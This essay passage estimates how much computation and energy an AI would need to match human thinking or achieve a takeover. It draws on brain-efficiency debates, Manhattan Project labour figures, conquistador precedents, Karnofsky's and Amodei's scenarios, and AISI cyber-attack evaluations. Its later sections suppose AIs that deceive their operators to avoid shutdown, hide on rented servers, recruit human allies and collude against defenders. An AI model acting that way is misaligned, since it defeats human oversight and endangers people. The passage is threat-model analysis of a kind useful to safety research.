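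Cannell's strongest reply is that his model correctly predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires, about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre. This doesn't establish a minimum energy loss, because a wire's loss also depends on the voltage. At 0.1 volts, ordinary chip wiring would lose about 2 femtojoules per millimetre, a fifth of Cannell's figure, and lower voltages would reduce the loss further.

In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, published in July 2023, the organiser gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who had first suggested testing the bound on a cable. The prizes were for new technical arguments, as judged by a self-described layman, so they don't prove who was right. But the organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, now thought the tile model was probably invalid.

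### What neuroscientists have found

Neuroscientists have also compared the brain's energy use with the Landauer limit. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, treat a neuron's membrane as a capacitor that must charge by 16 millivolts before the neuron fires, which takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries 6 bits, the neuron uses 4.5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, roughly 16 million times the Landauer limit. Inhibitory signals and leaking charge raise this figure about a hundredfold. *Brain activity and cognition* reports measurements showing that the blowfly visual system uses about 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit, also far above the limit.

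But Levy and colleagues also found a step that is close to the limit. About 5,000 synaptic inputs together produce the 16-millivolt change, so an average input contributes 3.2 microvolts at the place where the neuron triggers its spike, compared with about 3.8 microvolts of random thermal noise there. The inputs could hardly be weaker without being lost in the noise. By this analysis, 99.998 per cent of the energy goes into carrying signals to that place, and the remaining 0.002 per cent goes into adding them up.

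Levy and Calvert (2021) later drew up an energy budget for the whole human cortex in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. They separate the energy neurons use to combine their inputs (computation) from the energy they use to send signals over long distances (communication). A preprint of the study, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. The split depends on judgement, and an earlier version put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio of communication to computation at just over 20. In every version, computation alone uses 10^8 times the theoretical minimum energy.

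This is even further from the limit than Yudkowsky's estimate, but Levy and Calvert are counting something different, the bits of information that a neuron computes. They calculate that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic inputs to fire. At 6 bits per spike, that is about 400 inputs for each bit of output. If a machine had to erase one bit for every input, the gap would shrink from 10^8 to about 250,000.

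David Wolpert also expects neurons to use far more energy than the theoretical minimum to send signals. He told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit along its fibre. Wolpert helped to calculate that ribosomes, which assemble proteins, use only about 100 times the minimum energy. He thinks neurons are much less efficient, but says he doesn't know and that scientists are basically clueless about how the brain computes.

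*Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* reaches the opposite conclusion. It calculates a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts for the human brain, which uses roughly 3 watts for computing and communication, so the brain would be only 1.26 times above its limit. A limit of 2.37 watts implies that the brain erases 8 × 10^20 bits per second. With 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, that is between 800,000 and 8 million bits per event. Synapses store only about 5 bits each, so they are very unlikely to process that many. The paper itself describes its limit as a rough reference.

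### Brains and AI hardware on the same work

Computers, like brains, spend most of their energy moving information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. The brain avoids most of this fetching because its synapses both store the connection strengths and use them. Cannell calculates that moving 10^15 bits of connection strengths three centimetres across a graphics card would take 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

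A language model uses less energy per token when more people use it at the same time. At the ideal rate of 10^13 FLOP per joule, a model with 49 billion active parameters uses about 0.01 joules per token for arithmetic. Fetching the parameters at 4 bits each takes another joule, but one fetch can serve all the conversations the model processes together.

A person speaking at a normal rate uses about 6 joules of brain energy per token. Barak estimated that imitating a person, including unspoken thought, would take 28 to 280 tokens per second. A server shared by many users could produce tokens at that rate using 0.3 to 3 watts for arithmetic, plus a share of the server's memory energy, while a model serving one user would need about 28 to 280 watts. By this rough measure, current hardware is already about as efficient as the brain at the work language models do well. The comparison leaves out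 networks, cooling and everything the models still can't do.

The brain uses far less energy to learn than AI training does. Training GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP, which would use 7 × 10^12 joules on H100 chips at their peak rating, nearly 600 times what a brain uses in 20 years. The actual figure must have been higher, since chips never run at their peak throughout training. But developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, and by the peak-rating estimate, the training energy per copy is less than a brain's 20-year use once there are more than 600 copies.

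Simulating a brain in detail is much less efficient than doing the brain's work by other means. The Blue Brain Project built detailed simulations of rodent brain tissue. According to *Information Thermodynamics*, its supercomputer uses about 400,000 watts, at least 20,000 times as much as a human brain.

*The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence is very unlikely in the foreseeable future because its computations would need far more energy than civilisation can supply. One of its examples is Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s using 21 megawatts, or 8 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. That figure is for the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific work, and AI chips now perform over 100 times as many FLOP per joule at lower precision. The paper limits its claim to present semiconductor technology and accepts that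 superintelligence is possible in principle.

### What each side's figures imply

The table shows how many human-level minds the available power could run if Cannell is right, if Yudkowsky is right, and if machines never even match the brain.

| Assumption | Power per mind | Minds on 1 GW | Minds on 485 TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines use 1,000 times as much as the brain | 20 kW | 50,000 | 2.8 million |
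| Cannell's estimate for graphics chips with brain-like software | 1 kW | 1 million | 55 million |
| Machines equal the brain | 20 W | 50 million | 2.8 billion |
| Machines improve on the brain tenfold | 2 W | 500 million | 28 billion |
| Machines improve on the brain a millionfold | 20 μW | 5 × 10^13 | 2.8 × 10^15 |

Cannell's one-kilowatt figure is the power per copy when about 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network run together. He estimates that one graphics chip of 2021 had enough FLOP/s for one copy but less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it. The smallest such system would draw about a megawatt, even if only one copy were needed.

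Energy is not a barrier to human-level AI on either side's figures. *Brain Efficiency* concludes that the world could support billions of such minds at a kilowatt each, or up to a trillion at 10 watts each, without dramatically increasing its power production. But Cannell thinks an efficient brain rules out a sudden leap far beyond it.

Byrnes writes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he doesn't think the dispute over wires directly matters for the risk AI poses to humanity. He points out in the prize thread that an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage where he lives. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, those 20 kilowatts would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replies that the whole world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for only 250 million such AIs, but he agrees that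 a chip shortage would limit their number long before a power shortage did.

An operator could also use the power to run machines faster instead of running more of them. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine using 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 steps per second would need 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. A gigawatt would power 100 such machines, if engineers could cool them.

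Even if silicon chips could never think at the human level, living tissue can do so on 20 watts. Byrnes imagines an AI or a company that has mastered synthetic biology and grows brains in vats, with robots to tend them and liquid to cool them. These brains could be larger than any human brain because they would not have to be carried around. Cannell objects that they would take too long to train.

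## How much thinking went into the Manhattan Project and other decisive efforts

Past projects provide another way to estimate T, the computation needed for a decisive capability. If a group of people achieved something decisive, an AI that thinks as well as they did needs at most their total working time multiplied by the rate at which one brain computes. The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a good test case because the army kept detailed records of the project's staff and spending.

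### How many people built the bomb

The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944 and had hired about 610,000 by the end of 1946. These figures come from a once-secret hiring report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), who estimates that 485,000 of those hired joined before the war ended. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar total of more than 500,000.

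The totals are so much higher than the peak because people kept leaving. The construction site at Hanford, in Washington State, lost about 20 per cent of its workers every month. The number employed at one time is a better guide to how much work people did, since two workers who each stay six months do as much as one who stays a year.

Few of these people designed anything. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961) counts 2,231 staff in May 1945 at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. That was little more than a third of the town's population, which the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts at 6,000. About half of the staff were civilians, and nearly all the others were soldiers with technical skills. The count includes machinists, secretaries and messengers as well as scientists.

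Other scientists worked at universities such as Chicago and California, and engineers worked for the companies that designed and ran the plants. The calculations below assume 10,000 scientists and engineers for the whole project. This guess is probably generous, since it is more than four times the entire staff of Los Alamos.

### Where the money went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion the project spent through 1945, using figures from Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

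| Site or purpose | Cost in millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculates that about 80 per cent of the project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory received 4 per cent. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, told Congress in 1945 that without scientists there would have been no bomb, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

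The budget also provides a check on the figure of 10,000. For a time, Los Alamos gave no raises to anyone who earned more than $400 a month. At that salary, 10,000 people would earn $144 million in three years, which is as much as Los Alamos and the other research cost together. Since half of the Los Alamos money went on buildings and equipment, those two budgets probably covered fewer than 10,000 people at that salary. The check is rough because soldiers and junior staff earned less, and many of the engineers were paid from the plant budgets.

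### From working hours to FLOP

Six eight-hour days a week add up to about 2,500 hours a year. If 10,000 people worked at that rate for three years, their total working time was

10,000 × 2,500 × 3 = 7.5 × 10^7 hours = 2.7 × 10^11 seconds.

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that makes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the computation used to train GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for the low and high ends of Joseph Carlsmith's range. The last column assumes that a data centre uses its full gigawatt for computation.

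| FLOP/s per brain | Total FLOP | Energy at 10^13 FLOP per joule | Energy at the Landauer-based figure | Time on 1 GW today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 75 MWh | 0.025 kWh | 4.5 minutes |
| 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.5 GWh | 2.5 kWh | 7.5 hours |
| 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 750 GWh | 250 kWh | 31 days |

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the computation in the middle row would cost $750,000 today. At the Landauer-based figure of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, it would cost 25 cents. At the stricter ceiling of 10^16 FLOP per joule, which allows for real circuits and reliable signals, it would take 7.5 MWh and cost $750.

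The times in the last column are also unrealistic because many steps in designing a bomb depend on the results of earlier ones. A gigawatt would run ten million brain-equivalents at once, but they could not finish the design in one working day. A more realistic case is 10,000 AIs that think at human speed. They would need 10^19 FLOP/s, or one megawatt at today's efficiency, and if they worked around the clock they would put in the same total hours in about ten months. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, they would need 100 megawatts.

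The result doesn't depend much on who counts as a thinker. If we count everyone's working hours, including those of bricklayers and typists, and assume the project had its peak workforce of 125,310 for all three years, the total is 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A gigawatt data centre running at its ideal speed could do that much computation in about four days.

The conclusion doesn't depend on converting brains into FLOP either. A brain uses about 20 watts, so 10,000 brains used 1.5 GWh during those working hours. A machine that matched the brain's energy efficiency could do the same thinking with the same energy.

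These figures probably overstate what an AI would need, because some of the work was arithmetic, which brains do very inefficiently. Los Alamos had a group that solved equations numerically for its physicists, and most of the theoretical work relied on it.

The project's plants used far more electricity than its thinking would take today. According to records Wellerstein cites in a reply to a reader, the project used about 0.9 per cent of the electricity generated in the United States. The country generated more than 200 TWh a year at the time, so the project used roughly 2 TWh a year, over 200 times the 7.5 GWh in the table.

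### Waiting for materials and experiments

The project needed little thinking, but it took three years and $1.89 billion, mainly because uranium and plutonium were slow and expensive to produce. The Los Alamos schedule required a finished design by the time the plants had produced enough material for a bomb, and the laboratory met it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the first bomb for use in the war was ready on 2 August 1945, within four days of the last delivery of its nuclear material, so faster design work at that stage could have saved at most four days. Bad weather over Japan then delayed the attack until 6 August.

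Experiments also delayed the designers. Los Alamos at first planned to set off plutonium with a gun that fired one piece into another at 3,000 feet per second. The Naval Gun Factory took about four months to make the first two tubes, which arrived in March 1944. That summer, measurements of plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge showed that it contained plutonium-240. This isotope often splits spontaneously, and the neutrons it releases would have started the chain reaction before the gun brought the pieces together. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun and moved its staff to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

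With more thought, people might have predicted the problem, but nobody could confirm it until a reactor had made some plutonium to measure. Even the design laboratory's main warehouse moved an average of 54 tons of goods a day in June 1945.

Better thinking could still have saved some of the physical effort. Physicists at Los Alamos measured how neutrons multiplied in small spheres of uranium and plutonium, then calculated how large a sphere needed to be to sustain a chain reaction. Their prediction was very close to the size they later found by experiment. After the first test explosion, Oppenheimer proposed turning the uranium meant for one gun-type bomb into several implosion bombs. Wellerstein says that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because the change would take time. Solving implosion earlier might therefore have let the same plants supply more bombs.

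The Manhattan Project spent some of its money hedging against uncertainty about which methods would work. It built heavy water plants in case graphite turned out to be unsuitable for the Hanford reactors, and it hardly used their output during the war. It also enriched uranium by three methods at once. A designer who knew in advance what would work could have built less.

But thinking alone could not have enriched the uranium. The bomb also needed an aircraft to carry it, and Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project* puts the cost of developing and producing the B-29 bomber at about $3 billion, more than the bomb itself. The figure of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP covers only the thinking. An AI that did all of that thinking would still need factories, mines and people or robots to run them.

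### The German and Soviet projects

Germany's failure to build a bomb supports this view. Wellerstein argues that German scientists were not very far behind in their understanding, though they were wrong about several things. Germany never came close to building the industry needed to make a weapon. He considers this lack of industry much more important than how well Werner Heisenberg, the German project's most famous physicist, understood chain reactions.

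The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It had much less to work out, because spies had supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb. A reader of Wellerstein's blog adds that the Soviet team knew from the start that a bomb would work, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not know until their first test.

Despite these advantages, the Soviet project seems to have needed about as many workers as the American one. Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000, a similar share of the population. If the estimates are right, the stolen design saved little labour overall. Design was only a small part of the American budget, which may explain why. But the 600,000 figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show how many scientists the Soviet Union would have needed without its spies. The Soviet project therefore can't give us an independent estimate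 of how much thinking it takes to invent a bomb.

### Codebreaking and radar

Two other wartime efforts relied more on thinking and less on giant plants. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had about 10,000 staff at its peak. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which developed radar, had about 4,000. If Bletchley Park had employed its peak staff for six years and the Radiation Laboratory for five, the totals would be 5.4 × 10^26 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming each person worked 2,500 hours a year and a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. Both totals are too high because each organisation started small.

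Bletchley Park comes closest to an effort whose main product was thinking, since its staff turned intercepted radio messages into intelligence. But they needed listening stations to pick up the messages and purpose-built machines to search for the keys. The intelligence was valuable only because Allied ships, aircraft and armies could act on it. Similarly, factories had to build radar sets before radar could help anyone. Both efforts helped win the war, but neither was decisive alone.

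### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three conquests by much smaller groups:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. About two years later he had conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. The Spanish took another 40 years to secure the whole region.
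- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He completed the plan between 1506 and 1513.

These conquests took few FLOP. By the final attack on Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops. If all had been with him for two years and thought day and night, they would have used 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the estimate for the Manhattan Project. He also had 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Counting 200,000 of them for the three months of the siege adds 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 44 GWh at today's efficiency.

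The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, so they had far more brains on their side than the Spanish for most of the war. Total computation did not decide the outcome. Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and were more skilled at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of conquest. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training could have taken over Mexico. From this he infers that an AI might take over without most of the world's resources and with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning.

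Matthew Barnett objects in a comment on the essay that disease was the main cause of the European conquests in America. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and other illnesses that killed, by some estimates, up to 90 or 95 per cent of the native population of the Americas. He points out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, even though many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that had helped Europeans in America.

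The timing of the epidemics supports Barnett more strongly for the Incas than for the Aztecs. Smallpox had killed an Inca emperor and led to a civil war before Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage before the epidemic began, so disease can't explain his first success. But the inhabitants of Tenochtitlán then drove him out with heavy losses, and he captured the city only after smallpox had spread through the region.

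Disease played no part in Afonso's victories, which suggests that a small force can win without it. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion hasn't changed.

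Local allies are a greater problem for estimating T from these cases. About 99 per cent of the army at Tenochtitlán was local. Local people supplied most of the fighting, the food and the knowledge of the country, so the Spaniards' own thinking was only a small part of what the conquest took. Kokotajlo accepts this and suggests that an AI might likewise begin as an adviser to one human faction, help it defeat the others and end up in control. The AI's own computation could then be small, but the plan would depend on how easily it could recruit people.

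### Choosing successes in hindsight

All these examples except the German bomb project were successes, and people remember successes more easily than failures. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only favourable cases. The three conquerors came from the same small region and period, and he says not many similar attempts failed. He hadn't heard of Afonso when he began writing, and looked for a third case because the first two made him expect one.

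That prediction was successful, but he was looking only for a conquest, and defeats were easy to find. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Kokotajlo's essay itself mentions that the Incas wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

Failures matter less for an upper bound on computation than for a forecast. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a success takes, on average, ten times as much computation as a single attempt. A gigawatt used for a year at today's efficiency supplies about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 1,000 times the estimate for the Manhattan Project, so a tenfold correction hardly matters. But an AI that failed to take over might not be able to try again, however much computation it had.

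### How far the bound extends

The 10,000 people in the Manhattan Project calculation had already spent years learning physics, chemistry and engineering from teachers who had inherited the work of earlier generations. A brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years at the conventional rate. Including that much learning for each person raises the total to about 10^28 FLOP, which an ideal gigawatt data centre today could perform in 12 days.

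A much more generous allowance counts the whole American population of the time, about 140 million people, thinking day and night for three years. That makes 1.3 × 10^31 FLOP, or 370 TWh at 10^13 FLOP per joule, about three-quarters of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025. If each brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the requirement rises to 37,000 TWh, more than the world generates in a year, but at the stricter ceiling of 10^16 FLOP per joule that larger requirement falls to 37 TWh. This allowance leaves out knowledge from earlier generations, but an AI can learn much of that from books and papers instead of rediscovering it.

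The atomic bomb also did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Japan began to negotiate its surrender four days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the United States had the world's only nuclear weapons for the next four years. But it did not achieve world domination or stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, partly because it chose not to try and partly because the early bombs were few and hard to produce.

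The Manhattan Project is therefore good evidence that 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP of human-quality thinking can be enough to invent a weapon that no rival has, if a large industrial country is willing to build it. Taking over from human governments would also require overcoming people who fight back, possibly with AI of their own, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not have to do.

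## How much computation an AI takeover would need

The best-known attempt to put a number on T for a takeover is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument on Cold Takes that AIs could win by numbers alone. Other writers, such as Nick Bostrom, had worried mainly about AI far more intelligent than people, which could invent new weapons or manipulate anyone. Karnofsky accepts that danger but thinks AIs with only human ability would be enough. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation over the internet.

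The argument leaves motives aside. Karnofsky simply assumes that the AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity, then asks whether they would succeed.

### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors". He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for

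10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds,

or about 320 million years. Equally, it could run 320 million copies for one year. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

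Both inputs are uncertain. The training figure is about ten times what Cotra expected to be available in 2036, the year Karnofsky had in mind, and the running figure is about a tenth of her central estimate. At that central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, the computation used for training could run only 32 million copies for a year.

Electricity supply would not rule out either population. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, 320 million copies running at 10^14 FLOP/s each would draw 3.2 gigawatts in total. The population of 32 million copies, each needing ten times as much computation, would draw the same amount.

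The cost of the training run is a bigger obstacle. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's essay, calculates that 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Newer chips are much cheaper per FLOP. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 and its electricity cost about $33,000 over five years. If the chip always ran at full speed, it would perform 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so 10^30 FLOP would cost about $200 billion. The real cost would be higher, since chips are often idle and need buildings and networks.

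### A smaller training run

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 20 times GPT-4's, gives a much smaller population. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one copy uses 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so the training computation could run

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^22) ≈ 16,000 copies for a year.

The table repeats the calculation for other running costs.

| FLOP/s per copy | Copies for a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Copies for a year from 10^30 FLOP |
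|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 million | 3.2 billion |
| 10^14 | 160,000 | 320 million |
| 10^15 | 16,000 | 32 million |
| 10^17 | 160 | 320,000 |

Sixteen thousand workers would make a large company, but too small a group to rival humanity by numbers alone. But these figures come from spreading the training computation over a year. A computer that finished the training in three months could run four times as many copies at once, or 64,000 at 10^15 FLOP/s each, for as long as it kept operating.

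For a language model, the ratio of training to running computation depends mainly on how much text the model learns from. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token: 2 to process the token and about 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running the model takes only the first 2. If a model learns from D tokens and then works at 100 tokens a second, its training computation could run one copy for

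6D ÷ (2 × 100) = 0.03 × D seconds.

The number of parameters cancels out, so a bigger model doesn't change the answer. With 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta reported using for its Llama 3 models in 2024, the result is again about 16,000 years. To get 320 million years, a developer would need about 3 × 10^17 tokens, 20,000 times as many. People have written far less than that. AIs could produce most of those tokens while practising tasks, which is already part of their training. But the way developers trained the chatbots of 2024 doesn't imply a population of hundreds of millions.

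If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, the ratio would be far smaller. Steven Byrnes estimates it at 20 to 1, which would let a computer that trained such an AI in a year run only 20 copies of it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that the ratio matters much in practice, because he expects the parameters of any trained AI to leak sooner or later. Anyone with enough chips could then run it. The number of copies would depend on how many chips the world has, regardless of how much computation the training took.

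### AIs that think faster than people

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expects that the resources used to train it could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. He then imagines 50 million such "geniuses" who can take ten actions for every one that people take, and thinks they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if they chose to.

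Running a mind ten times faster takes ten times as many FLOP per second. If human speed takes 10^15 FLOP/s, a million copies at ten times that speed would need 10^22 FLOP/s, which would draw one gigawatt on today's hardware. Fifty million copies would need 50 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough for human speed, the fifty million would need only half a gigawatt. Depending on which estimate for the brain is right, one company could run Amodei's whole population soon or would need most of the world's data centres.

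Speed would help most with work that AIs can do entirely on computers, such as planning, programming and negotiating with each other. Amodei notes that the physical world or slower software may limit their speed on other tasks. He also thinks the odds of avoiding disaster are good if people act decisively and carefully.

### If the first human-level AI is expensive to run

Karnofsky's argument looks weaker if a human-level AI takes far more computation to run than he assumed. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, made this more plausible. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 model used about $3,000 worth of computing per task in its most expensive setting on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, many of which people can solve in minutes. At Ho and colleagues' chip and electricity prices, $3,000 buys at most 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as a brain-equivalent performs in five months.

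The price has since fallen by a factor of nearly 6,000. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the same test at $0.52 per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

But the first AI that can do something decisive may still need a very large amount of computation to do it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that performance on difficult tasks increasingly depends on how much computation a model may use while it works, and that tests that allow little computation can miss some abilities. If each copy needed 10^17 FLOP/s, the computation used for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run would be enough to run only about 160 copies for a year.

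Karnofsky says the owner could instead run fewer, larger models, and that their total productivity should be at least as high as that of several hundred million human-like copies. This is a reasonable reply if the owner can choose between many smaller models and a few larger ones, but it doesn't help if the smaller models can't do the work at all.

### Managing the copies and keeping them running

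*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also questions whether anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use. It gives the example of a manager who suddenly receives 100, 1,000 or a million extra staff. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage, but even 1,000 office workers need job descriptions, a hierarchy and someone to settle disputes. New products also need factories, trials, customers and often regulatory approval. The first developer might have only six months to two years before rivals caught up.

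The critique offers several ways around the management problem. Scientific research may divide easily into separate tasks, companies may learn to manage AIs before they reach the human level, and more capable AIs could supervise the others. The critique concludes that a takeover is plausible even without such large numbers of AIs. It therefore mainly challenges Karnofsky's estimate of how many AIs there would be, and leaves open how few would be enough.

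People could also try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky replies that a large population of AIs could probably find servers safe from shutdown, for example by recruiting human allies to rent them or by deceiving the company that ran them. From such a "headquarters" the AIs could earn money, recruit more people and build military strength. He thinks a huge population of AIs could fit in a small space, perhaps underground.

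A million brain-equivalents running on today's chips would be hard to hide, because they would draw 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and give off the same amount of heat. At the stricter ceiling of 10^16 FLOP per joule, they would draw only 100 kilowatts, which a large building could easily supply. If each AI needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, a million would draw one megawatt on today's chips. So more efficient chips could make a secret takeover easier, though present chips are efficient enough for an open one.

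The AIs might not have to hide. The critique suggests that the United States and China could build fortified AI sites with their own power supplies to protect their research from each other. If the AIs at such a site turned against their operators, outsiders might not notice, and if they did, they would find the site hard to attack.

### Opponents who also have AI

No fixed number of FLOP could guarantee a takeover, because defenders can run AI too. If a hostile AI controlled one per cent of the world's AI chips and people used the rest to run equally capable AIs against it, those AIs would outnumber its copies 99 to 1.

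Karnofsky answers that this balance of power works only if the defenders' AIs stay loyal. If AIs everywhere have goals that conflict with people's and are willing to cooperate with each other, the outcome depends on how strong all the AIs together are compared with people. The critique agrees that near-identical copies might understand each other well and cooperate easily. But it points out that people often fail to trust each other despite their long shared evolutionary history, and that copies trained for different jobs could become less alike.

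Using very few AIs might not be safer either. Karnofsky thinks that if people left most computers free of human-level AI, one escaped AI would face little competition for them. It could start with a few copies, recruit human allies, earn money and rent more servers. A takeover could then begin with very little computation, though it would need much more to finish. Hernán Cortés likewise depended on local allies for most of his army.

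Byrnes gives a man-made pandemic as an example of a danger that doesn't depend on relative strength. He thinks one or a few AIs with John von Neumann's ability could probably cause one, and that defence may be harder than attack. By his estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s, a few gaming PCs could run these AIs. About 130,000 of the graphics cards he has in mind had apparently been sold when he wrote in early 2023.

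If he is right, T for a catastrophe is extremely small. But taking over requires more than killing people, because an AI that wiped out humanity would have to keep its own power and chip supplies going. Byrnes imagines one that survives with a server, a solar cell and a single remote-controlled robot, which builds a second robot from scrap. The two then build four, and so on. He admits that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end graphics chips. At 700 watts per chip, each robot would need 7 megawatts, compared with 100 watts if the AI needed one brain-equivalent per robot.

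Recent evidence suggests that defenders' lead over attackers can be short. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the best closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Companies that use the best closed models to find weaknesses in their own systems therefore have less than a year to fix them before attackers can download a similar model.

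### What AI agents did in 2026

Nobody has tested how much computation a takeover would need, but AI agents have carried out smaller attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

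A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models. If a model has 100 billion active parameters, 100 million tokens take

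10^8 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

A brain-equivalent performs 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP in 20 hours, about 3.6 times as much. If we count failed attempts, the first version of Mythos Preview used up to 6.7 × 10^19 FLOP per success, almost as much as the brain-equivalent. The close match is partly luck, because a model ten times larger would have used ten times as much computation.

The model needed much less computation on shorter tasks. AISI also runs a set of narrower cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. Six of them would take human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six within the token limit on every attempt. At the assumed model size, 2.5 million tokens take 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which a brain-equivalent performs in eight minutes.

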